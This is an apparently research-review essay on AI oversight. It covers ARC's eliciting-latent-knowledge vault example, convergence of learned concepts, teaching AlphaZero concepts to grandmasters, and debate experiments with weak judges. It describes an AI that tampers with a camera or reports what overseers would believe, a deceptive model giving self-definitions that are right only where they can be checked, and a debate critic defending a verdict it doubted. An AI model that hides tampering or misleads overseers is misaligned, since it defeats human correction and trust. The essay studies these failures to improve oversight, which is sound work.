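The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), explains the problem with an imaginary vault.

An AI operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge those only by the video. A sequence that lets a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or that feeds the camera a false image, will look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

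If the AI predicts the video correctly, its internal state must somehow reflect the tampering, because the tampering is why the camera still shows a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They want to train a component, called the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

The question is simple, but the AI may have no single variable for the diamond's location. It might instead record what is at every point in space. The reporter would then have to search those points for the diamond and convert the result into "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". Ontology identification is the problem of finding how the AI's variables correspond to human concepts.

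Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator converts the AI's picture of events into human terms and answers from that. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the AI's actions and predicted video alone, and gives that as its answer. If the AI has made the camera show the diamond in place when it is gone, the translator will report that it is gone, while the simulator will report that it is safe.

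People can train the reporter only on cases they can label, and they would choose cases where they are sure what happened. In those cases, a person's beliefs would be correct, so both reporters give the same answers, and more examples of the same kind can't separate them. If people sometimes mislabel cases, training will favour the simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

### Labels from people who know more

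Christiano and colleagues consider a remedy that closely resembles sandwiching. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool a group of observers, then labels the case herself. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and she exploits one of them. The observers check three others and conclude that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observers gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

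This eliminates one bad reporter but not a slightly better one, which checks for all hundred flaws. The better reporter reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts, so it catches every trick a human operator can devise, unless the trick fools the AI too. It would fail only if the AI used a method that no human understands, such as corrupting the computer's memory through an unknown property of transistors. Because no human understands such a method, no operator can produce a training example of it, and no expert can write a sandwiching question about it.

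Christiano and colleagues then suppose that AI assistants expand the operator's knowledge. They assume that debate and similar methods work perfectly, and that the assistants honestly explain everything they can discover. But they argue that learning to predict something may be much easier than learning to explain it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might be far easier to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. The assistants might then never discover everything that the AI guarding the vault has learned.

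Christiano and colleagues also propose ways to penalise the human simulator directly. Training could favour simpler reporters, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the AI's own model could be so large that translating from it is more complicated than imitating a person. They also consider comparing answers across similar cases. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people could have noticed it might be detected if it answers differently in two nearly identical cases where the tampering is more visible in one. They found ways to make the simulator's task harder, but none that reliably rules it out.

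These arguments are about what could happen. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. They worry more about a messy mismatch between human and AI concepts, where people might not even recognise the AI's categories as categories. They don't expect a tidy one, where people think about objects and the AI represents only atoms. They were unsure how much ontology identification matters, estimating that it accounts for between 5 and 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty of getting a model to report what it knows.

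### A formal version

Christiano has also stated the problem formally. A human's model of the world contains a set of possible states, S. Each state is a whole course of events, such as a burglar entering the vault and leaving with the diamond. The prior, P, gives the probability of each state before the human has seen anything. The observation map, O, gives the video that each state would produce. A human who sees video ω considers the states that could have produced it and weights them by their prior probabilities:

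P(s | O(s) = ω)

An idealised human answers every question from this distribution.

The AI has its own states S′, prior P′ and observation map O′. It predicts the same kind of video, but its states need not correspond to the human's. An honest reporter needs a map c that takes each AI state s′ to the human state that describes the same events. The human simulator avoids this by working out which video s′ would produce and what a human would infer from it:

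c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this is what a guard expects over 1,000 nights:

| State in the guard's model | Nights | What the camera shows |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | 891 | Diamond |
| Diamond gone, camera working | 100 | Empty pedestal |
| Diamond gone, image faked | 9 | Diamond |

Tonight the camera shows the diamond. It would show the diamond on 900 of the 1,000 nights, and on 891 of those the diamond is in place. The guard is therefore 891/900, or 99 per cent, confident that the diamond is safe.

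But tonight the image is a fake. The AI's state s′ might describe voltages in the camera's circuits and the positions of atoms in the room, with nothing labelled "diamond" or "fake". Still, s′ rules out the diamond being on the pedestal. The map c takes s′ to "diamond gone, image faked", so the translator answers no. The simulator uses c*, which gives the guard's 99 per cent, and answers yes.

If the guard labelled all 1,000 nights from the video, the simulator would match every label. The translator would match 991, and training would penalise it for being right on the other nine. Leaving out doubtful-looking nights wouldn't help, because the nine faked nights look exactly like the 891 safe ones.

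Christiano suspects the simulator may also be easier to learn, since it needs only the human's P and O, not c, which might be very complicated. He isn't very confident in this argument.

The map c also discards anything human states can't express. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's doesn't, c preserves the fact that Alice is ill but not the cause. Christiano thinks this loss is probably tolerable, provided people have AI help as capable as the system they oversee. Events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand, and people can ask about those.

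One difficulty with relying on such questions is that people may not know which ones to ask. In an example from an online discussion of ontology identification, a surgical robot turns a dog's body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, so a reporter could truthfully answer that the dog is healthy. But the dog will starve, because its body can't use any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would easily understand the answer to "Will it be able to eat?", but would have no reason to ask.

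### Why shared vocabulary matters

The same notation can describe the handicaps in the earlier experiments. A judge who hasn't read the story uses the same kind of states, S, as the debaters and differs from them only in missing most of the observation, ω. When one debater writes "bounty hunters" and the other writes "masters", the judge and both debaters understand each term the same way. A judge with 90 seconds has the story in front of her but not enough time to finish the inference.

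A physicist judging a debate about chemistry has a coarser S than a chemist does, and may not distinguish between two ways a reagent can react. But chemists have named the distinction and described it in textbooks, so most of the map between their concepts and the physicist's is available. A chemist can also point out when a debater misuses a term.

When a system uses a superhuman abstraction, no human knows how it corresponds to human concepts. An advocate and a judge could use the word "diamond" throughout a debate, and no third person could confirm that the advocate was describing the diamond itself rather than what people would believe about it. Story and science tasks can't expose this failure because people who know the material wrote both the questions and the answer key.

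### Do all learners arrive at the same concepts?

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners in the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world's structure makes those concepts useful. If this is true, an AI is likely to have something close to our concept of a diamond, and c may be fairly simple.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner's concept must be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

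P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

The top line means that Λ accounts for everything the two observations have in common. H is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after one observation, so the bottom line means that either observation is enough to determine Λ. For example, Λ could be the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large region of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region give no further information about another.

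Bob's variable must also account for everything the observations have in common. Each observation determines Alice's Λ, so Λ is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it too. If an AI's variables fully explain how distant regions of a gas are related, they must determine the temperature, whatever form they take. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, no other kind of variable has this guarantee.

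The theorem doesn't cover everything an overseer needs. Natural latents don't always exist. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions, whereas a superhuman system is useful largely because it predicts things people can't. And proving that a translation exists doesn't provide a way to find it.

H is also an average, so it can hide rare failures. Before looking at the camera, the guard has about 0.50 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. Looking reduces this to about 0.07 bits on average. By that measure the camera determines the answer almost completely, but it misleads him on all nine faked nights.

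Wentworth and Lorell believe that concepts largely converge in practice. They note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be very hard if people divided the world in unrelated ways. They also cite the many features inside neural networks that people can recognise, and research comparing networks with each other.

In the best-known comparison, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks come to represent the world more similarly as they improve, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. One of their measures uses pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers list the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly, then do the same for the captions with a language model. The two lists tend to overlap more when the language model is more capable.

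Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity between representations rise with a network's size even when there is no real relationship. They corrected for this across 204 pairs of models by comparing each score with scores for randomly matched pictures and captions. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure that compares the whole layout of the representations, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between nearest neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are similar, but not on how far apart everything is.

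Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers report only the best match among many pairs of layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still showed more overall similarity after correction. They consider overall convergence an open question, and attribute much of the disagreement between studies to some using stricter tests of similarity than others.

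Other results are also mixed. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins have closely aligned representations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. But *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights are more alike (a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Some of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their input, but this similarity didn't extend to their reasoning.

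Agreeing on which things are similar also doesn't mean having the same concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a shared concept if they lack an account of what makes a representation stand for one thing rather than another.

### Convergence with people

Overseers need AI systems to share concepts with humans, and finding the same concepts in many AI systems doesn't show that humans have them too. Sixty models could all group molecules in a way no chemist ever has, which would make the grouping a natural abstraction for large neural networks but still a superhuman one.

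Comparisons with brains and human judgments give some reason for doubt. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, studied networks that recognise objects in photographs. More accurate networks were better at predicting the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual systems, but only up to about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. Beyond that, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well.

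Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object. The network that agreed best with people captured about half of the variation in these markings. More accurate networks agreed less with people and relied more on features such as backgrounds and textures. This is only indirect evidence about concepts, because a network that recognises a fish partly by the hands holding it may still group fish much as people do.

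Training can reduce this divergence. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the same parts of a picture as people, the networks became more human-like and predicted the neurons better. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained to sort pictures into a few broad categories matched human judgments of similarity better than networks trained on 1,000 narrow ones. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) finds that people understand a vision model's features better when the model organises things into the broad categories people use. Shared concepts therefore seem to depend partly on how developers train a system, and developers can't count on getting them just by making it more capable.

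Even complete convergence between the system's concepts and human ones would not determine which reporter training produces. A system that predicts people well will have accurate concepts of both the diamond and what a guard would believe about it. Convergence makes the direct translator easier to learn, but the labels still fit both the direct translator and a reporter that says what the guard would believe.

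### A contrived dictionary

A critic of the ARC report, writing from a logician's point of view, argues that even a reporter guaranteed to translate could translate wrongly. Training rewards the reporter when its translations make the human's answers true, and the simplest way to do this may be to choose a dictionary that fits those answers. For example, it could map "diamond" to the AI's representation of eggs if that made more of the labelled sentences true. A human translator who did this would soon confuse the people he was translating for, but the AI has no opportunity to object that it meant something else. A larger AI model also gives the reporter more dictionaries to choose from.

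In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a closely related problem in interpretability research. To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers often look for a map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's steps, then change the states and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm.

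They also showed this with untrained language models, whose weights were random. The algorithm identifies who receives something in a sentence. For example, if John and Mary go to a shop and John hands over a drink, the algorithm picks Mary. When the map was flexible enough, the untrained models appeared to follow the algorithm with 100 per cent accuracy.

Restricting researchers to simple maps avoids this absurd result. The restriction also has some empirical support. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, as one would expect if the models were gradually learning the algorithm. But some concepts in neural networks don't seem to have a simple encoding, and a strict limit would miss them. Christiano and colleagues had run into a similar problem when they considered penalising complicated reporters, since the correct translation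 may itself be complicated.

The critic proposes training the reporter to imitate specialists who study how networks work internally. These specialists would label parts of the AI's network, which would force the reporter to use the network's structure as well as human answers. They could start early in training, when the network is simpler, and follow each concept as it develops. This might catch a dictionary that confused diamonds with eggs. But the specialists can label only the parts they understand, so the reporter would still have no reliable examples of a concept that none of them had learned.

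## Can people learn concepts that a machine discovered?

If specialists could learn an AI system's concepts, they could label the parts of its network that they don't yet understand. The ontology gap would then become an expertise gap, which people know how to close by teaching. The main attempt to do this used chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). They published the study in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

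AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, but its concepts overlap heavily with ours. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from the trained network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They recovered concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy from the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent from the deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts people lack, or they may hold the human ones in a form that is harder to recover.

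### Finding a concept nobody has named

Before choosing a chess move, AlphaZero searches ahead through possible continuations. Its network turns each position into long lists of numbers called activations, one list per layer. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, written as a vector v. If a position has activations z, the dot product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present.

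They begin with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in strength, disagree about the best move. These positions are likely to involve something that AlphaZero learned late in training. For each one, they take the continuation that the search rates best and a worse one, then solve

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the better and worse continuations. The solution is a direction along which the better continuation scores at least as high throughout. (A vector of zeros would satisfy this trivially, so it doesn't count.) The quantity ‖v‖₁ adds up the sizes of v's entries, and making it small removes entries that aren't needed. Some plans work by preventing something, and for those the inequality is reversed. The researchers also add worse continuations that branch off later, which leaves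 fewer directions that fit.

They searched two layers in which AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more than human games do. They fed the network 17,184 positions and counted the independent directions its activations covered. In one layer, the activations covered 7,857 directions for grandmasters' games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's.

### Keeping the concepts that are teachable and new

This procedure produces many vectors, and some fit only a single position or represent ideas that players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected example positions, called prototypes, in which the concept's vector separates the best continuation from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version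 on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach. Selecting for a suitable student eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

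For novelty, they checked whether a concept is easier to build from directions found in AlphaZero's games than from those found in human games:

novelty(v) = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Here h₁ to hₖ are the main directions in the human games, a₁ to aₖ are those in AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the weights that give the closest fit. Each term is the error that remains after reconstructing v as closely as possible. They kept a concept only if the human directions left the larger error for every k they tried. This filter removed another 27.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

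The novelty score compares games, so it measures what people have played rather than what they have thought of. A grandmaster may know an idea but reject it as unsound, so it could be missing from the human games without being new to her. Schut and colleagues accept that a newly found concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage, but argue that it can still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces.

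### Four grandmasters

The four players had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase they looked for the best continuation unaided. In the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and in the third they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The schedule in the 2023 version allowed two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. Nobody described the concepts to the players or told them which puzzles shared one.

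| Player | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The journal gives the fourth player's gain as six points, which would be correct for 7 of 16. The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

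In one puzzle, the grandmaster moves a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it seems to waste time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, conventionally nine points of material for six, and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

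The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution. Schut and colleagues say AlphaZero's plans often combine familiar elements in ways that break the usual principles of play, such as protecting material and the king. These concepts may therefore be easier to learn than ones with no familiar parts.

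### Did the players learn the concepts?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, whole-number changes averaging 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. Chance alone would then produce a gain this large at least one time in fifty. This is still fair evidence that the players improved, but they could have improved without learning the concepts.

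After an hour of seeing AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply have become more willing to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players who routinely search for unobvious ideas are less open to this priming. The puzzles in the last phase may also have been easier. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, but four per concept is too few for differences in difficulty to even out.

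Unlike the network experiment, the human experiment had no comparison with random positions. If another group of grandmasters had spent the same hour on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and improved as much on the final puzzles, the gain would have come from practice with AlphaZero's style of play. This is a serious possibility because the student networks trained on a concept's prototypes also got better at random positions, so some of what the prototypes taught was evidently useful beyond the concept.

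A player can also choose AlphaZero's move without having learned its concept. The 2023 version describes a scoring rule that makes lucky guesses less of a problem by counting a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. But the researchers could compare the reasoning only with AlphaZero's continuations, because nobody had a statement of the concept itself. They offer rough descriptions of some concepts and warn that these may be incomplete. They also concede that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common.

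An overseer would need to recognise when someone applies a concept wrongly. Researchers could test this with near misses, such as the bishop puzzle with Black's pawn still at home. A player who had learned only that AlphaZero often sacrifices its queen would play the losing sacrifice, whereas one who understood the idea would decline it. A player might also pass through tacit skill alone. She could then judge such positions herself but would struggle to justify her verdict to anyone else.

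The results may not extend far beyond these four players. Schut and colleagues recruited from the top 0.004 per cent of ranked players because they expected only people at the frontier of chess to be ready for the concepts, and they think others might need a different kind of teaching. Each player also saw different concepts. Player 1's large gain may be due to the player's aptitude, an easy set of concepts or an unusually bad start, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

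The teaching was safer in chess than it would be in many other fields. Anyone who doubts a move can play out the position or consult another engine, so a mistaken lesson would eventually show up in lost games. AlphaZero was also trained only to win at chess, and nothing rewarded it for misleading the people who studied it.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught with examples, so they didn't have to put the concepts into words. But people who want to discuss a concept, or a judge who has to follow an argument about it, need some way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent words for this purpose.

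Hewitt and colleagues write H for the set of human concepts and M for the set of machine concepts. M ∩ H contains the concepts both have, H − M those only people have, and M − H those only machines have, including superhuman abstractions. They expect even the shared concepts to match less closely than they seem to. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

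Their method relies on the fact that a language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They add a new word w and put it into ordinary prompts, such as "Give me a w answer". Each prompt x comes with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. They then adjust the new word's embedding, E_w, to minimise the average of a loss

L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

which is low when the model favours the preferred response. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

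Two of the three demonstrations teach human concepts to a machine. When asked in ordinary English for long answers, Google's model Gemma never met the length requirements, but it often did when the prompt contained the new word. Another new word made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the unmodified model said 5 or 7 so often that it had only about a 20 per cent chance of hitting a randomly chosen target in 100 guesses. This second word raised that chance substantially.

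The third demonstration goes from machine to human, which is the direction an overseer needs. The researchers had Gemma score several of its answers to each question, then trained a word for "good" using the best and worst of them. Answers that were "extremely good" in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own scoring, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. After reading a few, the researchers saw that Gemma rates effusive answers highly and refusals poorly. This is useful to know, but they could state it in plain English, so they did not learn a new concept.

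Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words are not enough, although they may be able to describe any concept, because some descriptions may be very long and people can't communicate well if they have to repeat them each time. They accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. A word would help two grandmasters discuss one of AlphaZero's plans after both had learned to recognise it, but the word alone would not teach them the plan.

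### Asking the model what its word means

Researchers can ask a model to define a word it has learned. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple properties, including brevity, flattery and giving wrong answers, and asked Gemma what each word meant. The model had seen only examples of the words in use.

To test a definition, the researchers substituted it for the new word in the prompt and checked whether Gemma behaved the same way. They measured how much each prompt narrowed the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples. The new words closed 92 per cent of the gap on average. Long descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a dozen questions, closed 83 per cent. The first single-word synonym that Gemma offered closed only 25 per cent.

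Gemma suggested a strange synonym, "lack", for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because models respond to them as if they had a meaning that people don't recognise.

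A definition can therefore pass this test and still be uninformative or misleading to a person. The description of the wrong-answer word closed 127 per cent of the gap, more than the word itself did. But the description was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters and to include misspellings. Someone who read it would expect gibberish and might not suspect a fluent but wrong answer.

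The researchers scored the results with word counts and with other models as judges, so they didn't measure what people understood from the definitions. A direct test would give people a definition, show them two answers to a new question, and ask which one the model produced when given the word. The seven properties were also human concepts, chosen in advance. Another word stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property people can't easily judge by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when given the word, compared with 28 per cent when given five examples in the prompt. This shows that one model can learn another's preference through a word, but not whether a person could.

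### What teaching would cost an overseer

The players studied for an hour, which gave them four or five minutes per puzzle, or 15 to 20 minutes per concept. That is very little time, but they had decades of chess experience and still missed more than half of the final puzzles. Schut and colleagues think the players might have learned more with unlimited time, or with the chance to try moves and see AlphaZero's replies. Once a few experts had learned a concept well, they could teach it to others in the usual way, so many overseers might benefit from the effort put into the first lessons.

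A larger limitation is that Schut and colleagues could discard nearly all of their candidate concepts and teach a few that looked promising. An overseer who must decide whether a particular diagnosis is right needs the concepts behind that diagnosis, however hard they are to learn. The search also covered only concepts that correspond to a simple direction in the network, and it looked for one concept per plan when a plan may depend on several. The experiment is good evidence that some machine concepts can be learned by some people, but it gives no estimate of how many.

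Teaching also raises the question of whether the teacher can be trusted. Schut and colleagues took the concepts from AlphaZero's activations rather than relying on it to explain itself, selected the examples by a fixed rule and tested them on a separate student. This left little room for a teacher to bias the lesson. Overseers of other systems could take the same precautions, but they would still depend on the system's own evaluations to identify good examples, as the grandmasters depended on AlphaZero's.

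Asking a model to define its own concepts requires more trust. A deceptive model could give a plausible definition that is right in every case its overseers can check and wrong in the others. If it chose the examples, it could mislead them in the same way even if every example were correct. The overseers couldn't tell a misleading explanation from an accurate one, just as the guard of the vault can't tell a faked image from a real one.

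## Can a judge check work without understanding it?

Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a completed grid in a couple of minutes, whatever method the solver used. If overseers could check a system's work this way, they might not have to learn its concepts. Debate is meant to provide similar checks for tasks that have no simple rules. A critic searches a long answer for one claim that the judge can test and that must be true if the answer is right. If the claim is false, the judge can reject the answer without following the rest of it.

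Debate is less helpful for accepting an answer. If a claim is true, that shows only that one part of the answer is sound, so the judge also has to believe that the critic would have found any error.

### Debates with nothing hidden

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on tasks where the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton and colleagues had found little or no benefit from debate on such tasks.

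One model, the proposer, writes an answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads it and states whether it agrees. They then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is right. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

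Elasky and colleagues score the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For right answers, the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. They calculate a second F1 score for how well the judge picks out wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 75 per cent. Its F1 score is 0.86 for right answers but zero for wrong ones, since it caught none, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. A judge can't get a good score just by agreeing with the proposer.

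The five pairs of models came from Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Opus) and OpenAI (gpt-oss). The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge (%) | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy / debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74 / 65 | +14.0 | 99 / 98 |
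| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63 / 13 | +14.0 | 88 / 91 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61 / 29 | +15.7 | 100 / 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68 / 59 | +1.4 | 82 / 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65 / 52 | −0.2 | 67 / 53 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairs. It made no detectable difference in the other two, though a gain of three to five points could have gone undetected. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted a wrong answer on 16 per cent of problems in consultancy and 8.7 per cent in debate.

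The larger Qwen pair's gain from debate depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt urged the judge to be suspicious of the proposer's defence and to look for a counterexample. When the researchers removed those passages, the judge did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. They consider 7.3 the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the puzzle debates with the simpler prompt.

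### Why debate helped some judges

Only three of the five pairs improved, and Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in those three but not in the others. The debating model checked answers better than it produced them in all five pairs, so this can't explain why only three improved.

The first is that the critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the answer. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by less than a point, so neither could help its judge much.

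A further test supports this condition. The researchers kept the larger Qwen pair's debates and replaced the judge with a model the same size as the critic. The gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3.3, because the new judge was much better than the old one without a debate but no better with one.

The second condition is that the judge must test what the critic tells it. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking for 82 per cent of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but only 31 per cent in debate. When given two opinions, it tended to summarise them and choose one.

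The study has only five pairs, and both conditions fail in the same two, so it can't show which condition matters more. The type of task may matter too, since both puzzle pairs improved but only one of the three coding pairs did.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' online account of the work, says that debate helped once the judge was above a threshold of capability. They added this simpler summary after readers told them they had undersold the results. The paper's conclusion is more cautious: the judge's raw ability did not predict which pairs improved. Gemini 3 Flash benefited although it could solve only 13 per cent of the puzzles, while the gpt-oss judge did not benefit although it could solve 59 per cent of its coding problems. Those figures come from different tasks, so they don't refute the threshold.

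It is also unclear how much the judges contributed. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. For the larger Qwen pair, the critic's own verdict was wrong on 10.7 per cent of problems and the judge's verdict after the debate was wrong on 12.1 per cent. The corresponding figures were 9.1 and 8.3 per cent for Gemini, and 21.9 and 19.3 per cent for Opus. An overseer who ignored the arguments and copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well as the judge. The rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same one 94 to 99 per cent of the time.

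These results are good evidence for asking a second model to check the first one's work. They are weaker evidence that a judge can supervise models it doesn't trust, because copying the critic worked only to the extent that the critic was honest. Nobody had trained these critics to mislead or told them which verdict to give.

### What happened in the example debates

Elasky and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with two programming problems, described in both the paper and the online account. The full transcripts in an appendix contradict important parts of what they say about each problem.

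In the first problem, the program receives two numbers, n and s. It must construct a tree with n vertices, starting from a single root, so that the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. (A vertex's subtree is the vertex itself and everything below it.) If no such tree exists, the program must answer "No". The smallest possible sum comes from a star, in which every other vertex hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has size n and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has size 1, so the sum is

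n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

The proposer's program rejected s as too small only if it was less than n. Given n = 3 and s = 3, it output "Yes" and built a star whose sum is 5.

According to both accounts, the judge accepted this program when it had no critic, but rejected it in the debate after the critic pointed out the bound of 2n − 1 and the judge checked it. The online version credits the critic with finding a failing case, while the paper credits the judge. But in the transcript, the critic agrees with the program and reports no bugs. While preparing its first speech, it worked out the bound and noticed that the program might fail for n = 2 and s = 2, but it kept defending the verdict it had already given because its instructions forbade changing sides. This reasoning was meant to be private but appeared in the speech. The judge chose the case n = 3, s = 3 itself, traced the program through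 it, and marked both the program and the critic wrong.

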